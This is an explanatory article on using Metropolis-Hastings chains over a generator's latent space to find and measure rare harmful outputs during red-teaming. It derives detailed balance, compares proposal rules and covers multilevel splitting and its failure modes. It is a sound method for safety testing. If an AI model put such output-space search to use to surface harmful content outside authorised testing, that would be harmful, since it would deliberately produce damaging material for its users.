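# Metropolis-Hastings sampling in a generator's latent space: what detailed balance guarantees about finding rare failures

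## Rare failures and the limits of independent sampling

Metropolis-Hastings sampling draws samples from a probability distribution by taking a long random walk and accepting or rejecting each step by a fixed rule. Testers can use it for red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures in an AI system, because many generative models turn random numbers into outputs, and a walk through those numbers can stay near the few that lead to harmful ones. The accept-or-reject rule satisfies a condition called detailed balance, which determines the share of time the walk spends in each region in the long run. How useful that guarantee is to a tester depends partly on how poorly the simpler method of generating outputs at random and checking them works.

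A 2023 US executive order defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) calls this definition strikingly vague, since it leaves open which flaws count, who should look for them and whether looking is enough. Most red-teaming research involves searching over prompts. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) distinguishes this from output-space search, where the tester keeps one prompt and explores the different outputs the model can give. Sampling in a latent space is a kind of output-space search.

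### A generator and its failures

Take an image generator with its prompt held fixed. It starts from a latent vector z, a long list of random numbers, and computes an image x = G(z). G is the generator, and the space of all possible vectors z is its latent space. In normal use the software draws z from the latent prior p(z), here a standard Gaussian: each coordinate is an independent bell-curve draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The same z always gives the same image. (Some image generators add fresh noise as they go, and for those z has to include that noise too.)

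An automatic judge, usually another trained model, gives each image a harm score h(x) between 0 and 1. The tester picks a threshold τ, say 0.9, and counts an image as a failure if its score reaches τ. The failure set is then

F = {z : h(G(z)) ≥ τ},

which is a set of latent vectors, not of images. The total failure probability p is the chance that a draw from the latent prior lands in F. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, set up rare events in text the same way, with a score from a learned evaluator and a threshold.

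F may consist of several separate regions. Suppose the prompt asks for a busy street and the failures come in three kinds: a graphic injury, a recognisable real person in a degrading pose, and a hateful symbol on a wall. Each kind is a failure mode, treated as one region of F. Let the injury mode have probability 9 × 10⁻⁷, the real-person mode 9 × 10⁻⁸ and the symbol mode 10⁻⁸, for a total of p = 10⁻⁶. These numbers are invented, but uneven splits like this one make some of the later problems hard.

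### What independent sampling costs

Independent sampling draws each latent vector afresh from the latent prior. One draw misses the failure set with probability 1 − p, so the chance of at least one failure in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

a formula that Hajra and colleagues apply to repeated responses to a single prompt. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 draws it comes to about 9.5%. A tester who generates and scores a hundred thousand images will, nine times out of ten, see no failure at all. For a 95% chance of seeing one, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which takes n ≈ ln(20)/p, or about 3 million draws.

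Measuring p is more expensive than finding a failure. If k of the n draws fail, the natural estimate is k/n, with variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The product np is the expected number of failures in the sample, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up. When p is 10⁻⁶, three million draws yield three expected failures and a relative error of 58%. Reducing the error to 10% requires a hundred expected failures, or 100 million draws. Liu and colleagues suggest around 10⁶ samples for an event of probability 10⁻⁵, which gives ten expected occurrences and a relative error of about 32%.

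This noise also affects the reference values used to evaluate faster methods. Liu and colleagues drew 1,048,576 independent text samples from TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and estimated the probability of a toxic continuation of one prompt at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. That estimate rests on 13 toxic samples, so its relative error is roughly 28%. Two variants of their own method came within 1.0% and 4.2% of the reference, but both gaps are so much smaller than the reference's own error that the difference between them is weak evidence that either variant is more accurate.

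When no failure turns up, the estimate of p is zero, and the error formula doesn't help because it depends on the unknown p. The tester can still put an upper bound on p. The probability that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 once p exceeds about ln(20)/n, or roughly 3/n. Any larger p would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 100,000 images with no failures, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵, thirty times the true rate in the example. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ holds only for independent draws, so the correlated samples of a random walk need other bounds.

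Such rates would matter little for a system that ran a few thousand times a day, but OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published in November, reports 4 billion images a week across the company's products. If one in a million failed, there would be 4,000 failures a week, or about 570 a day. Under the rule of three, a generator that had passed the 100,000-image test could still be producing 120,000 failures a week. The volume can also change while the model's failure rate stays the same. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion images a week. For text, Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a one-in-a-million behaviour would appear 2,500 times daily.

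The same limit applies when developers test on realistic traffic. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a model shows a given behaviour on prompts like those of real users, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it loses resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

### What plays the part of a latent space in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*).

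The random picks supply a latent vector. To choose the first token, a sampler can lay the token probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draw a uniform random number u₁, and take the token whose stretch contains it. It does the same with u₂ for the next token, and so on. The prompt and the list of numbers determine the text, so the list can serve as z. z can also be Gaussian, because the normal cumulative distribution function converts each coordinate of a Gaussian vector into a uniform number. The lists of uniform numbers that produce a given completion fill a box whose volume equals the probability of that completion.

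In theory this matches the image generator exactly, but in practice the space is much rougher. A small change in u₃ has no effect unless it crosses the boundary of a token's stretch, in which case the third token changes and everything after it may change too.

Internal activations, the vectors of numbers that a model's layers compute before it outputs a token, are smoother. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, treat the final layer's activation as the latent vector, which has 512 numbers in their models. They fit a heavy-tailed prior to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then use Metropolis-Hastings steps to move towards activations for which one chosen token scores highest. The model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so only the inputs are random. Their models had one, two or four layers, and a single unlikely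 token is very different from a harmful answer. The fitted prior only approximates the real activations, and they attribute some of their most severe underestimates to its tails. They computed ground-truth probabilities from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per input distribution, a sample in which a token of probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times.

Other chains move through text itself rather than a latent space. Dorman and colleagues sampled completions from TinyStories-8M, a smaller relative of the story-writing model above. Each step of their chain keeps the prompt, cuts the current completion at some point, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the result. The rare events were completions with extreme reading difficulty or extreme probability, and the study did not use a harm score. Chains over prompts edit the input instead of the completion.

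There appears to be no published test of Metropolis-Hastings in the latent space of a large deployed model with harmful outputs as the target. The evidence comes from closely related experiments like these, and how far a result carries over depends a good deal on whether the experiment sampled latent vectors, activations or text.

### Three goals

A tester may want to find one failure, estimate the total failure probability, or cover the failure modes. A method can do well at one of these goals and badly at the others. Feffer and colleagues propose planning questions for red-teaming that similarly distinguish between illustrating a handful of vulnerabilities, identifying a broad range of them, and assessing the risk of a specific one. Dorman and colleagues separate estimating how likely rare events are from exploring what they look like and how to reach them.

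Finding one failure takes only a single z in the failure set, so any search that reaches one will do, even if it climbs the harm score and ignores how probable its latent vectors are. The result proves that the generator can fail and gives its developers a case to work on, but it barely constrains p, because a search that climbs the harm score may find the same image whether p is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹².

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes that an estimate of p can inform decisions about releasing models with hundreds of millions of users. For that purpose, a method that samples failures more often than they occur in normal use must correct for exactly how much more often it does so. It must also find some failures in the first place. Parulekar and Liu compared their method with estimators that search over input text, which frequently returned an estimate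 of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they never found an input that triggered them. Their method usually performed better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but a rival that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. The second weighting seems more natural for a safety audit.

Coverage is the share of the failure modes on a stated list that a test visits at least once. If the list has K modes with probabilities p₁ to p_K, independent sampling reaches an expected coverage of

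(1/K) × Σₖ [1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ].

For the street-scene generator, the same budget gives very different results on the three goals:

| Independent draws | Chance of at least one failure | Relative error of the estimate of p | Expected coverage of the three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 316% | 3% |
| 3 million | 95% | 58% | 40% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 10% | 88% |
| 300 million | over 99.9% | 5.8% | 98% |

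After 3 million draws, the tester will very probably have found a failure, and it will very probably be an injury. The chance that they have seen the hateful symbol is about 3%. Hajra and colleagues describe the same redundancy in language models, where most independent responses either repeat the usual refusal or converge on similar failures.

Human testers drift the same way. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some evaluators under time pressure kept probing a single risk area because it was easy to get harmful outputs there. The exercise would have looked productive if judged by the number of successful attacks, but a coverage figure would have revealed any neglected areas that were on the list. Coverage counts only listed failure modes, so missing an unlisted fourth mode would not lower it.

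## The Metropolis-Hastings chain and what detailed balance proves

Independent sampling misses rare failures because it draws from the latent prior, under which they have very low probability. A Metropolis-Hastings chain draws from a different distribution, which the tester designs to make failures more probable.

### The distribution the chain aims at

The tester multiplies the latent prior by a factor that grows with the harm score:

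π(z) = p(z) exp(λh(G(z))) / Z.

This is the target distribution. The exponential factor is the tilt, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0, the target is the prior. With λ = ln 1000, or about 6.9, the tilt multiplies the prior density by 1,000 where the image scores 1 and by 1 where it scores 0. The constant Z, the average of the tilt over the prior, makes the total probability equal 1. The tester doesn't know Z, but the algorithm doesn't use it.

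Because the prior stays in the formula, two equally harmful regions keep the relative weights they have in normal use.

A hard version of the target sets π(z) proportional to p(z) inside the failure set F and to zero outside it. Its samples are all failures, in the same proportions as in ordinary use. But a chain on the hard target has to start at a failure, so the tester must already have one. The tilted chain can start anywhere, and its target gives extra weight even to an image that scores only 0.5.

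*Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) uses the same tilted target on a generator's initial noise, with a reward in place of the harm score. It divides the reward by λ, so a small λ in that paper means a strong tilt. Tilting the outputs directly is harder, because the Metropolis-Hastings rule then needs the probability that the model gives to a finished output. *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise in many steps, and for which nobody can compute that probability efficiently. In latent space the corresponding quantity is a Gaussian density, which takes one line of code to compute.

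### One step of the chain

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, used one to calculate the properties of substances made of interacting molecules. Scattering particles at random mostly gave arrangements with negligible weight, much as drawing latent vectors at random mostly gives harmless images. They instead moved one particle at a time and accepted or rejected each move according to the change in energy. Their moves were symmetric, meaning a move and its reverse were equally likely to be proposed. Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, extended the method to proposals that favour some directions over others.

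From the current latent vector z, one step goes as follows.

1. Draw a candidate z′ from the proposal q(z′|z), a rule that gives the probability density of suggesting z′ from z.
2. Generate the image G(z′) and score it.
3. Compute the acceptance probability

   α(z, z′) = min{1, [π(z′) q(z|z′)] / [π(z) q(z′|z)]}.

4. Draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If it is below α, move to z′. Otherwise stay at z and enter z in the record again.

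Z appears in both π(z′) and π(z), so it cancels. The two q terms correct for an asymmetric proposal. If z′ is proposed from z more readily than z from z′, the chain accepts the move to z′ less often. With a symmetric proposal, the q terms also cancel, which leaves the 1953 rule. Each step requires one generation and one call to the judge, because the program can store the current state's score.

For the hard target, the rule rejects every candidate outside F. Metropolis and colleagues also ran this version, on 224 rigid discs in a square. They put the moved disc back if it overlapped another, which happened in about half of the moves.

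Metropolis and colleagues point out that the proof requires recording the old state again after a rejection. The chain often rejects moves away from a state with high target probability, and the repeats reflect that probability in the record.

### From the acceptance rule to detailed balance

Take two different states a and b. The chain goes from a to b when the proposal suggests b and the rule accepts it, so the probability of the move is P(a, b) = q(b|a) α(a, b). Suppose the current state has distribution π. The flow of probability from a to b in one step is then

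π(a) P(a, b) = π(a) q(b|a) × min{1, [π(b) q(a|b)] / [π(a) q(b|a)]}

= min{π(a) q(b|a), π(b) q(a|b)}.

Swapping a and b leaves the last line unchanged. The flow from b to a is therefore the same:

π(a) P(a, b) = π(b) P(b, a).

This is detailed balance. Mathematicians also call a chain with this property reversible with respect to π.

To get from there to the long-run distribution, add up everything that arrives at b in one step, including what was already at b and stayed:

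Σₐ π(a) P(a, b) = Σₐ π(b) P(b, a) = π(b) Σₐ P(b, a) = π(b).

The first equality applies detailed balance to each a. The last holds because the probabilities of all possible outcomes from b, including staying put, sum to 1. So if the current state has distribution π, the next state does too, which makes π a stationary distribution of the chain. In a continuous latent space, integrals replace the sums, and *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004) gives the proof in that form. The probability of staying put then needs its own term, equal to one minus the total probability of an accepted move. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) writes out this term for reward-tilted targets.

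Other acceptance rules also satisfy detailed balance. Hastings discusses Barker's rule, which for a symmetric proposal accepts a move from a to b with probability π(b)/(π(a) + π(b)). Between two equally probable states, Barker's rule accepts a proposed move with probability 1/2, while the Metropolis rule always accepts it. Hastings thought the Metropolis rule might be preferable for this reason, though he noted that little was known about the two rules' relative merits.

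### A chain on three states

Suppose the latent space is a line of three points, A–B–C, where A is harmless, B is borderline and C is a failure. With tilt strength λ = ln 1000, the tilt is 1 at A, √1000 ≈ 31.6 at B and 1,000 at C.

| State | Prior | Harm score | Prior × tilt | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.5 | 3.131 | 0.622 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.199 |

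The products sum to Z = 5.031, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. C's share rises from one in a thousand to about one in five.

The proposal suggests the left or the right neighbour with probability 1/2 each. At the ends one of the neighbours is missing, and a suggestion to go there leaves the chain where it is. Moves from A to B and from C to B go to a state of higher target probability, so the rule always accepts them. It accepts a move from B to A with probability 0.9/3.131 = 0.287, and one from B to C with probability 1/3.131 = 0.319. The flows are then

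- A to B: 0.179 × 0.5 = 0.089, and B to A: 0.622 × 0.5 × 0.287 = 0.089;
- B to C: 0.622 × 0.5 × 0.319 = 0.099, and C to B: 0.199 × 0.5 = 0.099.

They match in both pairs. B receives 0.089 from A and 0.099 from C, and keeps 0.433 from steps where the chain stayed at B, so its total is again 0.622 (allowing for rounding).

Suppose the tester records a state only when the chain moves. Each move either enters B or leaves it, so B makes up exactly half of the record. A's share is 0.237 and C's is 0.263. The failure state's share is too high by about a third, although the chain ran correctly.

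### Irreducibility, aperiodicity and the missing rate

Once a chain's state follows a stationary distribution, it does so at every later step, but a chain started elsewhere may never reach that distribution. Roberts and Rosenthal give a three-state example in which the chain can move between states 1 and 2 but cannot enter or leave state 3. The uniform distribution satisfies detailed balance and is therefore stationary, yet a chain that starts at state 1 never visits state 3.

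Irreducibility rules this out. A chain is irreducible if it can reach every region of positive target probability from any start. (The definition refers to regions because the chance of hitting one exact point in a continuous space is usually zero.) For an irreducible chain, π is the only stationary distribution, and the fraction of steps spent in any region converges to that region's probability under π, which is π(F) for the failure set. Testers rely on this convergence when they estimate these probabilities from a long run. It holds from almost every starting point under π, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) gives the stronger condition, Harris recurrence, that extends it to all of them.

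Hastings warned that users must check irreducibility in each application. *Nonreversible MCMC from conditional invertible transforms* (2020) observes that people often overlook this kind of check. The check is easy for the tilted target with a Gaussian proposal. Roberts and Rosenthal show that a Metropolis-Hastings chain is irreducible if the target density is finite and the proposal density is positive and continuous everywhere, as a Gaussian density is. The hard target needs more care because a proposal with a maximum step length, like the one in the 1953 method, can't cross a gap between two parts of F that is wider than that step. A Gaussian proposal can cross any gap, but the probability may be so small that it never happens in a practical run.

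Aperiodicity means that the chain doesn't cycle through separate regions on a fixed schedule. Roberts and Rosenthal's counterexample goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 with certainty. It spends a third of its time in each state, so its long-run averages are correct. But the starting state still determines exactly where the chain is after 3,000 steps, and the distribution of its state never settles. If a chain is also aperiodic, the distribution of its state after n steps converges to π. This matters if the tester wants to run many chains and keep only the last state of each. Metropolis-Hastings chains are rarely periodic, since a chain that can stay where it is has no fixed schedule. Removing the repeats from the three-state record removes these stays, and B then appears at every second entry.

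These results do not establish how long a tester should run the chain. The 1953 paper noted that its argument did not establish the speed of convergence, and Roberts and Rosenthal make the same point about the general theorem. The three-state chain shows how much that speed can vary. Started at A, it is at C with probability 0.080 after two steps, 0.182 after five and 0.198 after ten, by which point it has nearly converged. If the proposal picks each neighbour with probability 1/2,000 instead of 1/2, and otherwise picks the current state, all four flows shrink by a factor of 1,000 and still match in pairs. The chain has the same target and is irreducible and aperiodic, but after ten steps the probability that it is at C is only about four in a million. In a real latent space, moving from one failure mode to another is usually the slow part, and a chain can satisfy every condition above while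 staying in one mode for the whole run.

### Three ways to propose the next latent vector

The proof works for almost any proposal, so the tester is free to choose one that moves fast. The simplest is the random walk, which adds Gaussian noise to the current vector:

z′ = z + βξ, with ξ drawn from a standard Gaussian.

The step size β is a number the tester sets. The proposal is symmetric, so the q terms cancel and

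α = min{1, [p(z′)/p(z)] × exp(λ[h(G(z′)) − h(G(z))])}.

The problem is the prior ratio p(z′)/p(z). For a standard Gaussian it equals exp((|z|² − |z′|²)/2), and adding independent noise to d coordinates raises the squared length by about β²d on average. With d = 10,000 and β = 0.1, a step from a typical prior draw increases the length only from 100 to about 100.5, but the typical prior ratio is e⁻⁵⁰. Even if every image had the same harm score, the chain would accept only about six proposals in ten million. To accept a quarter of them, β must fall to about 0.023, and it must shrink in proportion to 1/√d as the latent space grows.

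When the dimension d is high, nearly all of a Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell at distance √d from the origin, and a random walk keeps stepping off it. *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (Moss, Ober and Diethe, 2025) makes the same point about methods that search a box in latent space.

The preconditioned Crank-Nicolson proposal, pCN for short, shrinks the current vector slightly before it adds the noise:

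z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βξ, with β between 0 and 1.

If z is a prior draw, each coordinate of z′ has variance (1 − β²) + β² = 1, so z′ is a prior draw too. The acceptance rule needs a little more than this, namely that the proposal satisfies detailed balance with respect to the prior. Up to a constant, the logarithm of p(z)q(z′|z) is

−|z|²/2 − |z′ − √(1 − β²) z|²/(2β²) = −[|z|² + |z′|² − 2√(1 − β²) z·z′]/(2β²).

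The right-hand side is the same when z and z′ change places. Therefore p(z)q(z′|z) = p(z′)q(z|z′), and these factors drop out of the acceptance probability:

α = min{1, exp(λ[h(G(z′)) − h(G(z))])}.

The acceptance probability now depends only on the change in harm score. If the score doesn't change, the chain accepts the move, whatever the dimension. With λ = ln 1000, it accepts a drop from 0.9 to 0.4 about 3% of the time.

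Cotter, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *MCMC Methods for Functions*, compared pCN with the random walk on a fluid mechanics problem where the unknown was the fluid's initial velocity field on a grid. As they refined the grid, adding coordinates, the random walk needed smaller and smaller steps to keep its acceptance rate, while one step size worked for pCN at every resolution. They also proved that the random walk rejects every proposal in the limit of infinitely many coordinates.

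pCN may help less in a latent space. When Cotter and colleagues refine a grid, the new coordinates describe finer and finer detail that the data hardly depend on. But a generator's 10,000 latent numbers may all affect the image. pCN removes the prior from the acceptance probability but not the harm score, so if the score changes sharply with small changes in many of those numbers, β still has to be small. In one of Cotter and colleagues' own problems, a groundwater model with a single measurement point, they tuned pCN to accept about 23% of its proposals, and its chains didn't converge in the available computing time.

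With β = 1 the old vector disappears from the formula, so each proposal is a fresh draw from the prior. This is the chain in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization*, and it is one of the few cases with an explicit rate. Roberts and Rosenthal prove that if, from every state, one step has probability at least ε of drawing from some common distribution, then after n steps the chain's probability for any event differs from the target's by at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For fresh prior draws and a score that never exceeds 1, we can take ε = Z/e^λ. In the street-scene generator with λ = ln 10⁶, we assume for simplicity that failures score 1 and everything else scores 0. Then Z is 2, the target puts half its probability on failures, and ε is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Getting the difference below 0.01 takes about 2.3 million steps. Independent sampling needed a similar number, 3 million draws for a 95% chance of one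 failure, because a chain that proposes fresh prior draws also has to wait for one of them to land in F. The chain can improve on independent sampling only by taking smaller steps that use what it has already found.

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA, uses the slope of the target as well:

z′ = z + (δ/2)∇log π(z) + √δ ξ.

δ sets the step size, and for a standard Gaussian prior ∇log π(z) = −z + λ∇h(G(z)). The −z term pulls the vector towards the origin, and the other term moves it towards higher harm scores. The gradient generally differs between z and z′, so the proposal isn't symmetric and the acceptance rule must keep the q terms.

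MALA needs a gradient through both the judge and the generator, which a tester with access only to a hosted model doesn't have. The gradient is also useless wherever the score is flat. For a language model driven by a list of random numbers, the score is flat almost everywhere, which leaves only the pull towards the origin.

Cotter and colleagues added a gradient term to the pCN proposal. *Psi-Sampler* (2025) applies this combination to the initial noise of score-based generators (a family that includes diffusion models) and compares it with MALA and with Langevin steps that skip the accept-reject test. It samples latent vectors for high reward rather than harm, then passes them to a second sampling stage. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) keeps that two-stage design but uses several chains that exchange states, because high-reward regions can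 be sparse and far apart.

pCN can also handle generators that add fresh noise as they go. Yang, van der Meulen and Sommer (2025), in *Neural Guided Diffusion Bridges*, describe its use on the random increments that drive a simulated diffusion process. They also caution that it can be computationally demanding when the process is strongly nonlinear or high-dimensional, and they propose a trained network as an alternative.

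### Small changes that lose the guarantee

A sampler can look like Metropolis-Hastings and produce plausible images but still have the wrong long-run shares, for example if its acceptance rule omits the q terms. Suppose a tester wants the three-state chain to spend more time near failures, and so lowers the probability of proposing a move out of C from 1/2 to 1/4 without changing the acceptance rule. The flow from C to B halves, and C's long-run share rises from 0.199 to 0.332, with no sign of the error in the output. With the q terms included, the rule would accept moves from B to C half as often, and C's share would return to 0.199.

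Step sizes that keep adapting cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. Many programs raise β when the chain accepts too much and lower it when the chain accepts too little. Any fixed β gives a correct chain, but an adapted β depends on where the chain has been, and the proof above assumed a fixed proposal. Drawing β at random at every step is fine as long as the draw doesn't depend on the chain's state, as Cotter and colleagues show for pCN. Adapting forever can also be valid, but it needs a separate proof. *On an adaptive preconditioned Crank-Nicolson MCMC algorithm for infinite dimensional Bayesian inferences* (Hu, Yao and Li, 2015) gives one, under stated assumptions, for a version of pCN that learns the shape of its steps from the chain's history. It is easier to tune β during a warm-up, discard those samples and then keep β fixed.

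COWBOYS, the molecule-design method of Moss and colleagues, departs from the textbook algorithm in several ways. Its generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that here turns a Gaussian latent vector into a molecule, and it uses a modified pCN chain to search for latent vectors whose molecules should beat the best one so far. Moss and colleagues say they altered the algorithm to use parallel hardware, and that the altered version is non-reversible and loses the usual guarantees. In their published algorithm, β also keeps adapting, the chains start from the best latent vector found so far with no warm-up, and only accepted states go into the output. When there are more samples than needed, a further step picks the most promising batch, and they note that this selection also breaks detailed balance.

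The printed acceptance rule also contains the prior ratio p(z′)/p(z), which cancels in the derivation above for a pCN proposal. If the rule is run as printed with a fixed β, it counts the prior twice, and the chain samples from p(z)² times the likelihood. For a standard Gaussian, p(z)² is proportional to a Gaussian with half the variance. In the 256-dimensional latent space of one of the paper's experiments, the shell containing most of the prior's mass would shrink from radius 16 to about 11.3, away from the region where the generator's input vectors normally lie.

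COWBOYS still found good molecules. After 300 evaluations each, it had a higher average score than seven other optimisers on 19 of 25 benchmark design tasks. Moss and colleagues argue that approximate samples are enough for their purpose, which seems right for optimisation. A tester who only wants one failing image could also accept approximate samples, but one who wants to estimate π(F) from the run couldn't, because the proportions of samples in the output no longer correspond to any known target distribution.

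A sampler can lose reversibility and still be correct. Detailed balance is a convenient way to prove that π is stationary, but there are others. Roberts and Rosenthal note that alternating two chains keeps π stationary if each chain does, although the combination usually isn't reversible. *Nonreversible MCMC from conditional invertible transforms* builds a family of non-reversible samplers with convergence guarantees. An altered chain still needs a proof of stationarity, and Moss and colleagues don't give one for theirs.

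The acceptance rule also needs accurate ratios. A judge that gives the same image a different score each time produces inaccurate ones, and Hastings found it difficult to say how such errors affect the result.

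## When a chain finds failures that independent sampling misses

A chain that takes small steps searches near the latent vectors it has already visited. This helps only if those vectors give some indication of where the failures are, and only the harm score can provide it. The score has to start rising before the chain reaches the failure set F, so that a borderline image is a better place to search from than an ordinary one.

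### A score that is zero until the first failure

Suppose the judge scores every failure 1 and everything else exactly 0. A pCN chain can reject a move only if the move lowers the score. Outside F the score is already 0, so the chain accepts every move. Until it finds its first failure, it behaves as if there were no judge, whatever the value of λ.

This puts a limit on how often the chain can succeed. Imagine a second walk with the same starting point and the same random noise that accepts every move, inside F as well as outside. The two walks are identical up to the first failure, so they are equally likely to find one. Start both from a draw from the latent prior. The pCN proposal turns a prior draw into another prior draw, so each of the second walk's n + 1 states lies in F with probability p. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities,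 which gives

P(at least one failure within n steps) ≤ (n + 1)p.

For the street-scene generator, with p = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 states, the limit is 10%, compared with 9.5% for the same number of independent draws. A slightly longer argument lowers the limit to the independent figure. Because pCN keeps a positive share of the old vector, no function of the state is negatively correlated with its own value one step later. By Jensen's inequality, the walk's chance of finding a failure is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which is the chance for n + 1 independent draws. With small steps the walk's chance is usually lower, since neighbouring vectors tend to give similar images and one miss is often followed by another.

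The bound of (n + 1)p also holds for any other proposal that satisfies detailed balance with respect to the prior. A nearly flat score is also a problem. If the scores of harmless images differ by at most 0.01, a tilt with λ = ln 1000 lowers the acceptance probability between any two of them by less than 7%, so the chain moves among them almost as freely as it would with a flat score.

A chain with a flat score doesn't help find the first failure, but it tends to stay near one after reaching it. With λ = ln 1000, it accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves out of F, so after finding one injury it will generate many variants of it. A tester who already has a failure can start the chain there and collect variants immediately.

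### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of fairly common ones. The tester chooses rising score thresholds, which define nested sets F₁ ⊃ F₂ ⊃ … ⊃ F_m = F, and writes the failure probability as a product:

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × … × P(F_m|F_{m−1}).

Multiplying six factors of 0.1 gives 10⁻⁶. Engineers use a version of this method, called subset simulation, to estimate how often structures fail. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) estimates the first factor with ordinary random sampling and the others with Markov chains. A run on the image generator could go as follows.

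1. Draw 1,000 latent vectors, or particles, from the prior and score their images.
2. Set the first threshold at the score that the best 100 reach, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 particles again. Run each copy for 20 pCN steps, accepting a candidate only if its score is at or above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next threshold would reach τ, then count the failures.

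The survivors already follow, at least approximately, the prior restricted to scores above the threshold. The chain in step 3 targets this same distribution, and detailed balance ensures that the chain leaves it unchanged, so the chain needs no warm-up. It runs for 20 steps to separate copies of the same parent, which all start at the same place.

Six levels require five refills, which take 1,000 + 5 × 1,000 × 20 = 101,000 evaluations in total, including the initial 1,000. If the 1,000 particles at each level were independent, the estimate of each factor would have a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. Over six levels these variances add up to about 0.054, which gives a relative error of √0.054, or about 23%. For the same precision, independent sampling needs 1/(0.054 × 10⁻⁶), or about 18.5 million draws, roughly 180 times as many evaluations.

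The number of evaluations saved depends heavily on how rare the event is. For p = 10⁻⁹, nine levels need 161,000 evaluations and give an ideal relative error of 28%. Independent sampling would need about 12 billion draws for the same precision. There is no saving for p = 10⁻³, where three levels need 41,000 evaluations and independent sampling reaches the same precision with 37,000.

These figures assume that 20 steps make the copies as informative as fresh draws, which may be far from true. If each refilled set of 1,000 is only as informative as 100 independent particles, the total relative variance rises to 0.009 + 5 × 0.09 = 0.459 and the relative error to 68%. Independent sampling would need 2.2 million draws to reach the same error, so splitting would still take only about a twentieth of the computation.

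A second assumption is that the score can separate the best tenth of the particles from the rest. With a score of 0 or 1, all of the first 1,000 particles will almost certainly tie at 0, so no threshold can separate them. The easiest case is a score that rises steadily in one direction. If it depends only on the first latent coordinate, and failures begin where that coordinate exceeds 4.75, the six thresholds are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. An independent draw, which usually lands near 0, has to exceed 4.75 at once, while the particles can get there in steps not much longer than one unit. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) introduces the method with a similar case, in which the failures fill one side of a straight line in the plane.

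### When the levels lead away from the failures

The third assumption is that the particles that do well at an early level are the ones whose neighbours fail later. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) complained that many papers on subset simulation use examples much like the straight line, and constructed other examples in which the method goes wrong.

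One of them has two latent coordinates, u₁ and u₂, both standard Gaussian. The system fails if u₁ exceeds 4, which has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or if u₂ exceeds 5, which has probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. About 99% of failures are therefore of the first kind. The score is a safety margin that falls to zero at failure, and it is the smaller of two parts:

- the u₁ part falls slowly from 0.85 at the origin to 0.5 at u₁ = 3.5, then quickly to 0 at u₁ = 4;
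- the u₂ part falls quickly from 2.3 at the origin to 0.3 at u₂ = 2, then slowly to 0 at u₂ = 5.

At the first level, the 10% of points with the smallest margins are split about evenly between the two directions. To get below the next threshold, a margin of about 0.27, a point needs u₂ above 2.33 or u₁ above 3.73. The second condition is much harder to meet and accounts for only 1% of the new set. Breitung used 500 samples per level and kept 50, so the expected number of kept samples in the u₁ direction is only 0.5. Most runs therefore lose that direction, follow u₂ to the less probable kind of failure, and end with an estimate about a hundred times too low.

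The run shows no sign of this problem. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) describes the same outcome, in which the sampler produces failures and meets its stopping condition without having explored the most probable part of the failure region. The paper develops a branching variant of the method to deal with this.

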